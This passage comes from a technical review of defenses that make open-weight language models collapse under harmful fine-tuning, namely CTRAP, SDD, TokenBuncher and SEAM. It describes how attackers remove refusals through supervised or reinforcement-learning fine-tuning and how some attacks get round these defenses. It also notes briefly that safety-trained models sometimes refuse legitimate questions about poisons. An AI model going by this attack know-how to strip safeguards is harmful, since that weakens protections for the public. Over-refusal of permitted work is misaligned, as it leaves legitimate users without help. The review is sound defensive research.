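SEAM aims to raise the benign loss during an attack, but it doesn't specify what the collapsed model should write. Three other methods aim for more specific failures. CTRAP trains a model to repeat a single word once harmful training begins to take hold, SDD teaches it irrelevant answers that harmful training then makes it unlearn, and TokenBuncher adds noise to its less likely word choices. CTRAP and SDD, like SEAM, were designed to defend against supervised fine-tuning, while TokenBuncher defends against reinforcement learning.

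### From unlearning to collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, started from the finding that unlearning defenses wear off during harmful fine-tuning. They protected one copy of Llama-2-7B with RepNoise and another with negative preference optimization, which trains a model away from harmful answers. They then fine-tuned each copy on 500 harmful examples and tested it on 500 unseen harmful requests. At first both defenses worked, and the protected models had a higher loss on harmful answers than an undefended model. After about 400 steps that difference was gone, and the protected models ended up about as harmful as the undefended one.

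Yi and colleagues blame the general adaptability of language models. They argue that a model that can still read, reason and learn from examples will relearn harmful behavior, whatever specific knowledge it has lost. But the two methods may only have hidden the harmful knowledge, as many unlearning methods seem to, in which case better unlearning might be enough. Yi and colleagues instead concluded that the attack itself should make the model lose its general abilities.

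### CTRAP's simulated harmful step

CTRAP, short for "collapse trap," needs a precise target for collapse. Yi and colleagues chose a fixed token e, such as "error," and defined a loss that is low when the model predicts this token at every position, whatever the conversation is about:

$$L_{collapse}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p_\theta(e\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is an ordinary prompt, y is its ordinary answer and y_{<t} is the part of the answer before position t. A normal model might give "error" a probability of 0.1% at each position, which gives a collapse loss of 6.9. If the probability rises to 90%, the loss falls to 0.1.

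Nobody wants to release a model that writes only "error," so CTRAP applies this loss at a different point in parameter space:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{align}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{collapse}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{harm}(\theta)\big)$$

The inner level simulates an attack by computing the gradient on harmful examples and taking one step of size α in the direction that would teach the model to answer them. The outer level then adjusts the released weights θ so that the model is safe and helpful at θ but prone to collapse after the simulated step. Yi and colleagues set both α and λ to 0.1.

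The earlier expansion shows how a single simulated step could affect a longer attack. If g_harm and g_collapse are the gradients of the two losses at θ, then

$$L_{collapse}(\theta-\alpha g_{harm})\approx L_{collapse}(\theta)-\alpha\,(g_{harm}\cdot g_{collapse})$$

The alignment term keeps L_collapse(θ) high, because a model that writes "error" can't give good answers. Training can still improve the second term by making the two gradients point the same way. SEAM makes harmful learning conflict with ordinary ability, whereas CTRAP makes learning harm almost the same task as learning to say "error".

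Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, −2) and the collapse gradient is (2, −4). Their dot product is 10, so a harmful step of size 0.1 lowers the collapse loss by about 1, which multiplies the probability of "error" by about 2.7. If that probability starts at 0.1% and every later step has the same effect, "error" becomes almost certain after seven steps. In a real model the gradients change from step to step, and CTRAP checks only the first step.

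Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises sharply under harmful fine-tuning and stays low under benign fine-tuning. This conflicts with their formula, by which the loss should fall when the trap works and be high for a healthy model. The curves may show some other quantity, or the collapse loss with its sign reversed. The sample answer they print does fit the formula. After harmful training, the model begins a sentence with "There are no" and then repeats "error" to the end. *Antibody* (2026), which presents another defense, also describes CTRAP as training the perturbed model to produce fixed tokens in response to ordinary prompts.

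### CTRAP's results

The tests simulate attacks through a hosted fine-tuning service. Some attackers uploaded only harmful examples, between 100 and 500 of them. Others hid harmful examples among movie-review sentences labeled by sentiment, with the harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the data. A classifier judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 1,000 harmful requests, and the table gives the average percentage it marked as harmful. "Undefended" means a model with ordinary safety training.

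| Model | Only harmful data: undefended / CTRAP | Mixed data: undefended / CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 39.4 / 5.2 | 16.2 / 2.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 34.2 / 10.4 | 22.7 / 3.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.4 / 1.5 | 15.4 / 1.3 |

The large reductions don't show that the models collapsed. A model that kept refusing would also get a low score, and the main experiments don't measure general capability after an attack. This matters most for the mixed data, where Yi and colleagues report that the model learned harm more slowly and the trap acted more gradually, so an attacker may have ended up with a safe, working sentiment classifier.

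The detailed results for Gemma also fit poorly with the idea of progressive collapse. The CTRAP model gave harmful answers to about 2.5% of the requests after training on 100 to 300 harmful examples, 7.2% after 400, and 11.3% after 500. If harmful training steadily destroyed the model, more of it should not have made the answers more harmful. CTRAP still helped a lot, since the undefended model reached 65.5%.

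To test the effect on benign users, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 500 examples each of sentiment, news topics and grade-school math. CTRAP raised average accuracy from 93.0% to 93.7% on sentiment, lowered it from 85.6% to 84.9% on news, and left it at 40.7% on math, where Qwen lost 3.0 points and Gemma gained 3.1. Like SEAM's scores on legitimate tasks, these results don't show whether the model keeps its other abilities.

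The trap also needs careful tuning. In one set of tests with 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness score was 2.2 when the step size α was 0.1, but 12.2 when it was 0.01 and 10.5 when it was 1. Yi and colleagues think a step of the wrong size doesn't resemble the real attack closely enough. Changing λ had a similar effect. Planting the trap takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training.

A bigger worry is that CTRAP can damage a model before anyone attacks it. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied CTRAP with its default settings to three newer models. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 60.2% on grade-school math and from 57.2% to 27.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The other two models also lost at least 11 percentage points on each test. A developer could hardly release a model with losses this large, though better settings might reduce them.

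### SDD's irrelevant answers

In *SDD* (self-degraded defense), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) pair each harmful request with a well-written answer to an unrelated question, then fine-tune the model on these pairs without simulating an attack. Asked how to cyberbully a child, for instance, the model learns to reply with facts about J.K. Rowling. The dataset has about 8,000 pairs and covers 14 categories of harm. A similarity check replaces any answer too close to the request, such as a chemistry lesson paired with a question about bombs.

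Harmful fine-tuning makes the harmful answer to a request more likely and the model's original answer less likely. In an ordinary safety-trained model, the original answer is a refusal, so the attack removes refusals. The original answer in an SDD model is good, helpful text, so Chen and colleagues infer that the attack will train the model away from good text in general and leave it unable to follow any instruction. They accept that the model may learn the harmful answers in the attacker's dataset, but expect it to fail on new requests.

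The argument is weakest where it generalizes from one kind of prompt to all prompts. Suppose the model gives the Rowling answer to the bullying question 90% of the time, and the attack lowers this to 5%. That change doesn't require the model to get worse at answering "Who is J.K. Rowling?" A capable model wouldn't talk about Rowling in reply to a question about bullying anyway, so the change could even bring the model closer to normal. The damage spreads only if the model uses the same features in both situations and can't easily separate them. SDD may create that overlap, but the argument doesn't show that it does.

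The mathematical version of the argument has a further problem. Chen and colleagues write the attacker's goal as maximizing

$$\frac{\pi_*(y_c\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_*(y_c\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\pi_*(y_o\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)}$$

where y_c is the harmful answer to the request x, y_o is the model's original answer, π_θ is the model during training and π_* is the ideal model for the attacker. They conclude that π_*(y_o | x) falls. But π_* is a fixed target, and only π_θ changes during training. Taken literally, the expression grows when π_θ makes the harmful answer less likely, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants. The argument in words survives this mistake, because fine-tuning on one answer does lower the probability of the others.

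### What SDD's theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified model, a classifier with two kinds of features. Reliable features always point to the right answer, while unreliable ones point to a random answer with probability p. The theorem assumes that fine-tuning ends at a weighted average of the original model and a nearly ideal model for the attacker's data. Accuracy on general tasks then rises with a score. If the two models share no features, the scores are

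$$\text{original}=\frac{n_v+(1-p)\,n_s}{\sqrt{n_s}},\qquad \text{fine-tuned}\le\frac{n_v+m_v+(1-p)(n_s+m_s)}{\sqrt{n_s+m_s}}$$

The original model has n_v reliable and n_s unreliable features, and the attacker's ideal model has m_v reliable and m_s unreliable ones. According to the theorem, the fine-tuned model is less accurate than the original in some cases where the original has more reliable features than the ideal model (n_v > m_v) and fewer unreliable ones (n_s < m_s).

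Fine-tuning can lower the score. This happens, for example, when p is 0.5, the original model has two reliable features and one unreliable one, and the attacker's ideal model has three unreliable features and no reliable ones. The original model then scores 2.5, and the fine-tuned model scores at most 2. The published proof ends with an inequality that can never hold, but an earlier condition in the proof is enough to guarantee the drop, and this example meets it.

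This result is much weaker than a developer needs. The theorem doesn't predict how large the loss will be, and in the example with two possible answers, it guarantees only a drop from 99.8% to about 99.0%. It also doesn't cover every attack. Most importantly, it doesn't involve SDD's irrelevant answers. An ordinary model that refuses harmful requests could meet the same conditions, yet ordinary models often keep most of their abilities under harmful fine-tuning. So the theorem can't explain why SDD would make a model more fragile.

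### SDD's results

Chen and colleagues tested SDD on Qi and colleagues' benchmark by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The undefended model gave answers with the worst harm grade to at least half of the requests each time, while the SDD model never gave any. SDD was less effective on the base version of Llama-2-7b, which had no earlier safety training. That model gave such answers to between 15.1% and 21.2% of requests with SDD, compared with 43.3% to 56.7% without it.

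A rate of zero doesn't mean every answer was harmless. Even before an attack, the SDD chat model's average harm grade was 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.06 for the original. This may be because the SDD model changes the subject instead of refusing. Chen and colleagues made a variant that states a refusal before the irrelevant answer, and it resisted attacks about as well.

They measured general capability with MMLU and with OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The benign fine-tuning used ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

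| | Llama-2-7b: MMLU / OpenBookQA | Llama-2-7b-Chat: MMLU / OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.9 / 31.4 | 46.4 / 33.4 |
| SDD | 45.8 / 31.8 | 47.0 / 33.0 |
| SDD after benign fine-tuning | 45.9 / 32.6 | 49.1 / 35.0 |
| SDD after harmful fine-tuning | 25.8 / 13.4 | 29.3 / 13.8 |

SDD produced the pattern a self-destructing model should show. It reduced capability by at most half a point before release, and both models kept their scores under benign fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning brought MMLU scores close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

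But the table has no undefended model after harmful fine-tuning, so the attack itself may have caused some or all of the drop. Other experiments gave conflicting results. In Wang and colleagues' tests of SEAM, the undefended Llama-2-7b-Chat kept nearly all of its capability, while Feng and colleagues found that harmful supervised training seriously damaged undefended models. Chen and colleagues used different data and settings from both, so only running the same attack on an undefended model could show how much of the drop came from the attack.

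The sample answers in the SDD paper suggest that collapse doesn't fully explain the defense. After harmful fine-tuning, the SDD model still gave irrelevant answers to simple harmful requests, as it did before the attack. If this is because the original training still works, SDD is at least partly blocking the harmful training. On harder requests, which take more general ability, the model seemed unable to do the task.

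### Harmful reinforcement learning

CTRAP and SDD assume that an attacker has harmful answers for the model to imitate. With reinforcement learning, the attacker needs only harmful requests and a second model that scores the target model's own answers for harmfulness.

Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on undefended models, using about the same amount of computing power for each. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful answers are responses to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of dangerous requests. WMDP-Evil is the team's rewrite of WMDP, in which every question states a malicious purpose.

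| Attack | Harmful answers | Grade-school math | WMDP-Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, medium learning rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, high learning rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

Supervised training strong enough to make the model very harmful also destroyed much of its math ability. Reinforcement learning made the model even more harmful with almost no such loss. This agrees with the earlier finding that models forget less when they learn from answers they wrote themselves. It is a problem for any defense that relies on forgetting, because an attacker can avoid most of the damage that a careless supervised attack naturally causes by switching to reinforcement learning.

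CTRAP did little to stop harmful fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues ran four reinforcement learning algorithms on three models. On average, undefended models gave harmful answers to 77.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, and models with CTRAP to 72.9%. CTRAP simulates a step of supervised training on harmful answers, and reinforcement learning may change the weights in a different direction that doesn't trigger the collapse.

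### How low entropy removes the training signal

TokenBuncher tries to deprive reinforcement learning of something to reinforce. Its main quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99.9% and the other 0.1%, it is 0.008.

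A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why uncertainty matters. It samples K answers to a request, gives each a reward R_i, and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all the answers are the same refusal, they get the same reward, so training favors none of them and the model learns nothing.

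For example, suppose a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time. If it is trained on groups of four answers, 34% of the groups will contain at least one harmful answer that training can reinforce. If the model complies only 0.1% of the time, that share falls to 0.4%, so nearly all of the attacker's training is on groups of refusals.

Feng and colleagues also prove a bound on the gradient of the attacker's objective J:

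$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\bar H}$$

where H̄ is the average entropy over the attacker's requests. The constant C depends on the largest possible reward, on how far the model has moved from its starting point and on how sensitive its outputs are to the weights. As the entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient, whatever the reward. The square root makes this guarantee fairly weak for moderate reductions. Going from 50/50 to 99.9/0.1 cuts the entropy by a factor of almost 90, but the bound by a factor of only about 9.

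The bound also depends on the attacker's requests, which the developer doesn't have. Feng and colleagues first tried lowering the entropy directly on their own harmful requests. After an attack, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 42.5% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 78.6% without a defense. The model had become certain of its answers to most requests, but it still gave varied answers to a few, including some harmful ones, and the attack exploited those.

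TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning for the defense too. The model writes its own answers to 10,000 harmful requests and gets a higher reward for lower entropy. Because it mostly refuses such requests already, it learns to refuse with near certainty. Exploring many answers also exposes the rare cases that the direct method missed. On 800 benign requests, the model instead gets a higher reward for staying close to its original version, measured by KL divergence.

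### Noise among the unlikely tokens

Low entropy makes every alternative to the refusal unlikely but keeps the alternatives in roughly the same order, which leaves a weakness. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99%, a token that begins a harmful answer has 0.9%, and all the others share 0.1%. If an attacker pushes the refusal token's probability to zero and the others keep their proportions, the harmful token's probability rises to 90%.

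TokenBuncher's second part, the Token Noiser, scrambles these alternatives. On harmful requests, it trains the model toward a target that gives the normal token y* a probability of 1 − λ and divides the rest at random:

$$L_{noise}=-(1-\lambda)\log p(y^*)-\lambda\sum_{v\ne y^*}\tilde z_v\log p(v)$$

The random shares z̃_v add up to 1 and λ is 0.01, so the target splits 1% of the probability among the alternatives to the refusal token. Training draws new shares each time, which makes the split even on average. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each alternative gets an average probability of about one in ten million. If an attacker then removes the refusal token, no harmful token is much more likely than the other alternatives, so the model picks almost at random and writes gibberish.

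Training uses only the low-entropy part for the first 25 of its 200 steps, then alternates between the two parts. The noise hardly shows in normal use because the model almost never picks those tokens.

Feng and colleagues tested what the noise adds by leaving it out. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B after an attack with GRPO.

| Defense | Harmful answers | Grade-school math | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-Evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
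| None | 78.6% | 89.2% | 57.1% | 65.3% |
| Low entropy only | 2.2% | 89.0% | 57.2% | 46.7% |
| Low entropy and noise | 0.3% | 68.8% | 45.1% | 8.0% |

Low entropy was enough to block the ordinary attack on refusals, and it left the model's abilities intact. The noise caused the loss of capability, which was only partial, since the model still solved more than two thirds of the math problems. The defended model's score of 8.0% on WMDP-Evil after the attack doesn't show that it lost any knowledge, because it had already scored 8.1% before the attack, presumably because it refused most of the questions.

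The noise mattered far more against an attack designed to counter low entropy. With low entropy alone, the defense failed: the model gave harmful answers to 71.9% of the requests and kept a math score of 87.8%. With the noise, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% and its math score fell to 58.4%. As with SEAM's cosine term, the part of the defense that damages capability seems to matter mainly when blocking fails.

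### TokenBuncher's results

Across the three models and four algorithms, attacked TokenBuncher models gave harmful answers to about 0.6% of requests in two benchmarks, compared with about 63% for undefended models. (The paper's text gives 0.28%, which doesn't match its table.) Training five times as long didn't help the attacker. On Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, the rate was at most 0.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, gave harmful answers to about 12% of requests, no more than before the attack.

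The defense generalized less well to requests in an unfamiliar style. When the attacker trained on requests framed as role-play and invented scenarios, the rate rose to about 14%. Adding a tenth of that data to the defense's training brought the rate back below 1%, but a real developer might not know which style to add.

Mixing in benign data didn't defeat TokenBuncher either. After an attack with 90% math problems and 10% harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers to at most 0.25% of the test requests. Feng and colleagues don't report the model's math score after this attack, so we can't tell whether it lost any capability. As with SEAM and CTRAP, blocking alone could explain the result.

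Before any attack, TokenBuncher changed accuracy on grade-school math by less than two points on all three models. The defended 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved about as fast as the original on harmless tasks, both in supervised training on arithmetic puzzles and in reinforcement learning on math problems. When Feng and colleagues then attacked the fine-tuned models, the rate of harmful answers was at most 0.64%, so ordinary training had not removed the defense. Again, these tests don't cover the model's other abilities.

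Supervised training is the larger gap in TokenBuncher's defense. TokenBuncher makes the model nearly certain to refuse, which removes the training signal when the model learns from its own answers. A supervised attacker supplies the answers, so the signal remains, and the gradient on a token is largest when the model gives it a low probability. When Feng and colleagues ran supervised training before reinforcement learning, some harmfulness returned, though the model also got worse at math. Adding SEAM's self-destruction term made the decline in math steeper, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still get a harmful tone out of the weakened model.

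### Forgetting or a planted response

The methods differ in what they tie to harmful learning and in how much of the attack they try to foresee.

| Method | What harmful training should bring about | Training it anticipates | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | A higher loss on benign data | Supervised | General loss of ability |
| CTRAP | A higher probability of one fixed token | Supervised, simulated for one step | "error" on every prompt |
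| SDD | The loss of good but irrelevant answers | Supervised, not simulated | General loss of ability |
| TokenBuncher | More random tokens | Reinforcement learning | Gibberish |

CTRAP's collapse looks most like a planted response. Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a score of 10, "Rome" 6 and "error" 0. If harmful training adds 20 to the score of "error" on every prompt, the model writes "error" more than 99.9% of the time, and the collapse loss is close to zero. But "Paris" still scores far higher than "Rome." Yi and colleagues argue that a model trained to ignore its context doesn't need to maintain the features it uses to understand language. That may be true over a long attack, but their loss doesn't require the model to lose any knowledge, and they don't check whether that knowledge remains inside the collapsed model.

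SDD comes closer to relying on catastrophic forgetting. Before release, it trains the model to give irrelevant answers, but it does not teach the model any particular response to give after collapsing. If SDD caused the drop on MMLU, the drop is a side effect of the attacker's training, as forgetting was in McCloskey and Cohen's network. But the OpenBookQA scores of about 13% are a reason for caution, because the questions have four choices and a model that had forgotten the answers and guessed would score about 25%. The attack may have given the model a systematic preference for wrong answers, which further training might correct more easily than a loss of knowledge.

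TokenBuncher trains the model to respond noisily only to harmful requests, so the model can answer them with gibberish without having forgotten anything. The developer never trained the model to fail at math, so the drop in math needs another explanation. Perhaps the attack amplified the noise until it spread to ordinary prompts. If so, the model may still have the ability to solve the problems but occasionally output a wrong token, which is enough to ruin a long calculation.

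Zheng and colleagues tested whether a lost skill returns after brief retraining. A similar test could distinguish between these possibilities, but the main experiments on CTRAP, SDD and TokenBuncher don't include one. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed SEAM model and largely failed, so SEAM is the only one of the four methods with direct evidence that the damage is hard to reverse.

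## Whether legitimate fine-tuning can be spared

The third premise of the case for a self-destructing model is that people can still train it for legitimate purposes without destroying its general capability. This matters more the harder a collapse is to reverse. The premise could hold for users whose data is very different from an attacker's, but it can't hold for those who need to teach the model the same things an attacker does.

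### What selectivity requires

How much fine-tuning damages general capability depends on how it moves the weights and on the slope and curvature of the capability loss at the released weights. The developer wants any harmful training to cause large damage and any legitimate training to cause almost none. Preparing the weights before release changes the slope and curvature, but they are then the same for every user. Legitimate training is therefore spared only if it avoids moving the weights in the directions in which harmful training damages capability.

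Legitimate fine-tuning doesn't have to avoid the damaging directions completely. Suppose a harmful run raises the loss by 4, which cuts the typical probability of a correct word by a factor of about 55, and all the damage comes from movement in that run's direction. Suppose also that a legitimate run moves the weights equally far, and that c is the cosine between the two movements. Its loss then rises by 4c if the damage comes from the slope term, and by 4c² if it comes from curvature.

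| Overlap c | Damage from slope | Damage from curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A small overlap does little harm to legitimate fine-tuning, especially if the trap relies on curvature. At an overlap of 0.9, the legitimate user loses nearly as much as the attacker, whether or not the trap relies on curvature.

### A retailer, a hospital and a poisoner

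A retailer, a hospital and a poisoner might all download the same self-destructing model. The retailer would train it on customer service conversations. The hospital would train it on toxicology so that emergency doctors could ask about symptoms, doses and antidotes, and the poisoner would train it on toxicology too.

If the hospital and the poisoner start from the same released weights and use the same data, settings and random seed, they end up with identical models, because the result of training doesn't depend on the user's purpose. A defense that makes the poisoner's model collapse therefore makes the hospital's collapse too. Blocking the model from learning the harmful skill doesn't help either, because the hospital wants it to learn that same skill.

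Real datasets would rarely be identical, but a small difference may not be enough for a trap to tell them apart. Suppose the hospital and the poisoner share 95% of their data, and the gradients on their remaining 5% are perpendicular to each other and to the gradient on the shared part. If all three gradients are equally long, the cosine between the two users' overall gradients is 0.997 at the first step. It can fall later, because the gradient on the shared examples shrinks as the model learns them. A few openly harmful examples can also have a large effect, as when ten of them removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. So a trap might separate two similar datasets if one contains material that no hospital would use.

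In that case the trap would be responding to content, which sometimes reveals intent. Many requests in BeaverTails, the dataset behind both SEAM and CTRAP, openly ask for help with something harmful. But a poisoner could also learn from an ordinary textbook. Casper and colleagues list the "inherently contextual nature of harmfulness" among the reasons training data is hard to filter, and the same difficulty applies here.

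A developer could try to target harmful intent more closely by tying the collapse to the loss of refusals instead of to a subject. Yi and colleagues describe CTRAP this way, as a trap for persistent attempts to reverse a model's safety alignment through training. The hospital might still trigger the collapse, because safety-trained models sometimes refuse legitimate questions about poisons, and the hospital would have to train those refusals away. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it comply with harmful ones. SEAM's test with sensitive but legitimate requests was more encouraging, though it used only LoRA.

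### Harmless data that erodes safety

Even harmless data like the retailer's can weaken a model's safeguards, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 with the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. Researchers later studied which harmless examples do the most damage. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one study pointed to examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, which have nothing to do with a user's intentions. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of weakening in models that process sound.

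A loss of refusals alone doesn't show that harmless training moves the weights toward a trap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this movement directly in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned models on harmful data, including BeaverTails, and recorded the directions in which the weights moved. Then they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. The weights drifted further along the harmful directions throughout this training, while their movement along a direction taken from safety training stayed near zero. The model's safety score dropped only from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, then fell below 1 after the drift slowed.

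This is worrying for methods that use BeaverTails to simulate the attacker, because harmless training may move the weights toward the same place. But the drift is a distance, and the overlap c also depends on how far the weights moved in other directions. Qwen3-8B was also an ordinary model, whereas a developer could try to separate harmful and harmless training before release.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* suggests that this separation would take a lot of work. It compared the weight changes from harmful training, safety training and training on math problems. In models with ordinary safety training, the harmful and math changes overlapped most. The researchers then trained models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data, and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting change in weights. Without filtering, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's math accuracy from 74% to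 81% and its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.30 to 1.96. With half of the candidate directions filtered out, accuracy was 75% and harmfulness 1.60, so the filter removed most of the math gain but only about half of the increase in harmfulness.

These experiments tested only for separation along straight directions in unmodified models. SEAM shows that a developer can create some separation. In the plots by Wang and colleagues, the gradients of Alpaca and BeaverTails batches mix together in the undefended model, at least in the plane shown, and point in opposite directions after the defense. The plots leave out the main axis of variation, along which the two kinds of gradient already differed. Alpaca and BeaverTails also have very different content, and nobody has shown the same separation for datasets with similar content, such as toxicology data from a hospital and toxicology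 data from someone who wants to poison people.

### When a legitimate user triggers the collapse

A user who triggers a complete collapse loses a training run. They can download the original model again, so the direct loss may be small, but they may not know what went wrong, because a poorly chosen learning rate also produces gibberish. The user might try many other settings before suspecting the data. If the data is the cause, every setting that teaches the skill may also collapse the model.

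A partial collapse could be worse because the user might not notice it. A retailer would probably test the model on customer questions in one language and miss that it had become unreliable in others. A hospital might find that the model names the right antidote but discover only later that it now makes more mistakes calculating doses.

The person who triggers a collapse may not be the one who caused most of the drift. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification by different people, sometimes in different countries, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable for a problem. If a company fine-tuned a self-destructing model on harmless data and published it with weights that had drifted most of the way to the point of collapse, the next user could trigger the collapse with a small amount of equally harmless data. This is speculative,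 since the main experiments on these defenses test benign fine-tuning in a single round, but the sudden drop in safety after a long drift in Qwen3-8B makes it plausible.

The defense would also hinder safety researchers, who have to fine-tune a model for harm to find out how dangerous it could become. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the risks of open-weight models, and knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them before release. If a self-destructing model collapses in a researcher's test, the cause could be a strong defense or badly chosen settings. The developer could give selected researchers an undefended copy, but independent researchers would have to work around the defense first.

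The defense interferes least with the developer's own fine-tuning, because the developer can keep an undefended copy, update that, and reapply the defense before each release. The copy would need good security, since anyone who stole it would bypass the defense. Other companies that build on the published model don't have an undefended copy to work from.

Even a fairly accurate trap could hurt more legitimate users than attackers, because legitimate users are more numerous. Suppose 100,000 people fine-tune a model for legitimate purposes and 100 for harm. A trap that stops 90 of the attackers and misfires on 1% of the legitimate runs ruins 1,000 legitimate runs, or about 11 for each attacker it stops. That could be a good trade if the attackers would otherwise have caused mass casualties, but a poor one if they only wanted a model that produces profanity.

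The damage from a misfire also depends on the defense. A model that mistakenly blocks fine-tuning fails to learn one skill, while one that mistakenly collapses also loses its other skills. The method in *Antibody* is milder than either because it reduces the influence of harmful examples during fine-tuning. If it misjudges a harmless example, the user mostly loses the benefit of that example. But it works only if the defender controls the training, so it suits a hosted service better than an open-weight release.

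### Why the usual benign tests are too easy

The papers on self-destructing models mostly test legitimate fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment, news topics and grade-school math, and the defended models generally do about as well as undefended ones. These tasks resemble the retailer's. Their content has little in common with the harmful data, so a defense that also damaged the model when it was fine-tuned on them would be almost useless.

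The benign tasks used to test these defenses may also require too little learning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing on tasks that a model does poorly without additional training, and checking that a defended model improves in about as many steps as an undefended one. The main results for SEAM and CTRAP give accuracy after benign fine-tuning but not before, so it is hard to tell how much the models had to learn. Yi and colleagues used only 500 examples for each task. A hospital teaching a model an unfamiliar subject would probably change the weights more than these tests did.

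Among SEAM's tests, a set of medical exam questions comes closest to the hospital's case. The questions cover subjects such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and psychology, but toxicology is not a separate subject. The harmful data used to build the defense doesn't concentrate on medicine either, so there is no attack on the same subject to compare with this test.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2 and Mistral models on the sentiment and math datasets used in these easy tests, or on code, makes the models easier to attack. Defended models still learned the sentiment and math tasks without an obvious collapse, which is modest evidence that a trap can tolerate some erosion of safety.

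A more informative test would pair legitimate and harmful training on the same subject. Researchers could, for example, train one copy of a defended model to find and repair software flaws and another to find and exploit them, using the same learning rate and amount of data. They would then measure each copy's general capability as well as its new skill. None of the main experiments on SEAM, CTRAP, SDD or TokenBuncher does this.

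### Accepting some lost fine-tuning

A defender can reply that a model doesn't have to be trainable on every subject. If toxicology is dangerous enough, perhaps nobody, including the hospital, should be able to teach it to a published model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* raises the related possibility that developers might want to prevent training in high-risk fields such as health, law, finance and the military, even where the training isn't explicitly harmful.

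This has some precedent in biology. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that developers have begun to leave dual-use data, which has both beneficial and dangerous uses, out of the pretraining of open-weight models, accepting that the models will be less useful to some legitimate researchers. Safeguards on what a model will answer involve a similar choice. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that some developers refuse broad categories of biological questions, while others allow more at the risk of giving out information that helps with misuse.

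The reply is most convincing when the possible harm is very severe and few legitimate users need the skill. It is also more convincing if those users have another way to train the model. For example, a hospital could fine-tune an undefended version on the developer's servers after the developer had verified its identity. The developer should also publish which subjects the defense covers, so that users don't discover the limits through failed training runs.

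Even then, blocking would be better than collapse if both were equally hard to get around. The aim is to deny everyone one skill, and destroying the rest of the hospital's model doesn't help with that. Collapse is worth the extra damage only if it stops attackers whom blocking would not.

The defense also has to stop attackers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* warns that fine-tuning may recover dangerous capabilities even after developers have filtered the pretraining data. If fine-tuning can also restore them in a self-destructing model, the defense takes a useful tool from a hospital that follows the rules without stopping a determined poisoner. Legitimate users whom the defense shuts out may also publish ways around it that attackers can then use.

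Someone also has to decide which skills to give up. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves the definition of harm to the defender, and acknowledges that any definition is contentious and may protect some groups at the expense of others. A developer in one country would make that choice for everyone who downloads the model.

This reply works much less well for cybersecurity than for toxicology. Many people have legitimate reasons to train a model to find software flaws, and many need to do so on their own machines because the code is confidential. If a trap made that training impossible, defenders would lose a tool for fixing their software, while attackers could still turn to another open-weight model.

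## Whether an attacker can learn the harm and keep the capability

Even a perfectly selective trap is useless if attackers can get around it. The fourth premise of the case for a self-destructing model is that an attacker can neither avoid the loss of capability nor repair it. The fifth is that this loss makes the attempt not worthwhile. Both depend on what happens after release, when the attacker can keep trying but the developer can no longer change the released model.

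### Public methods for preventing forgetting

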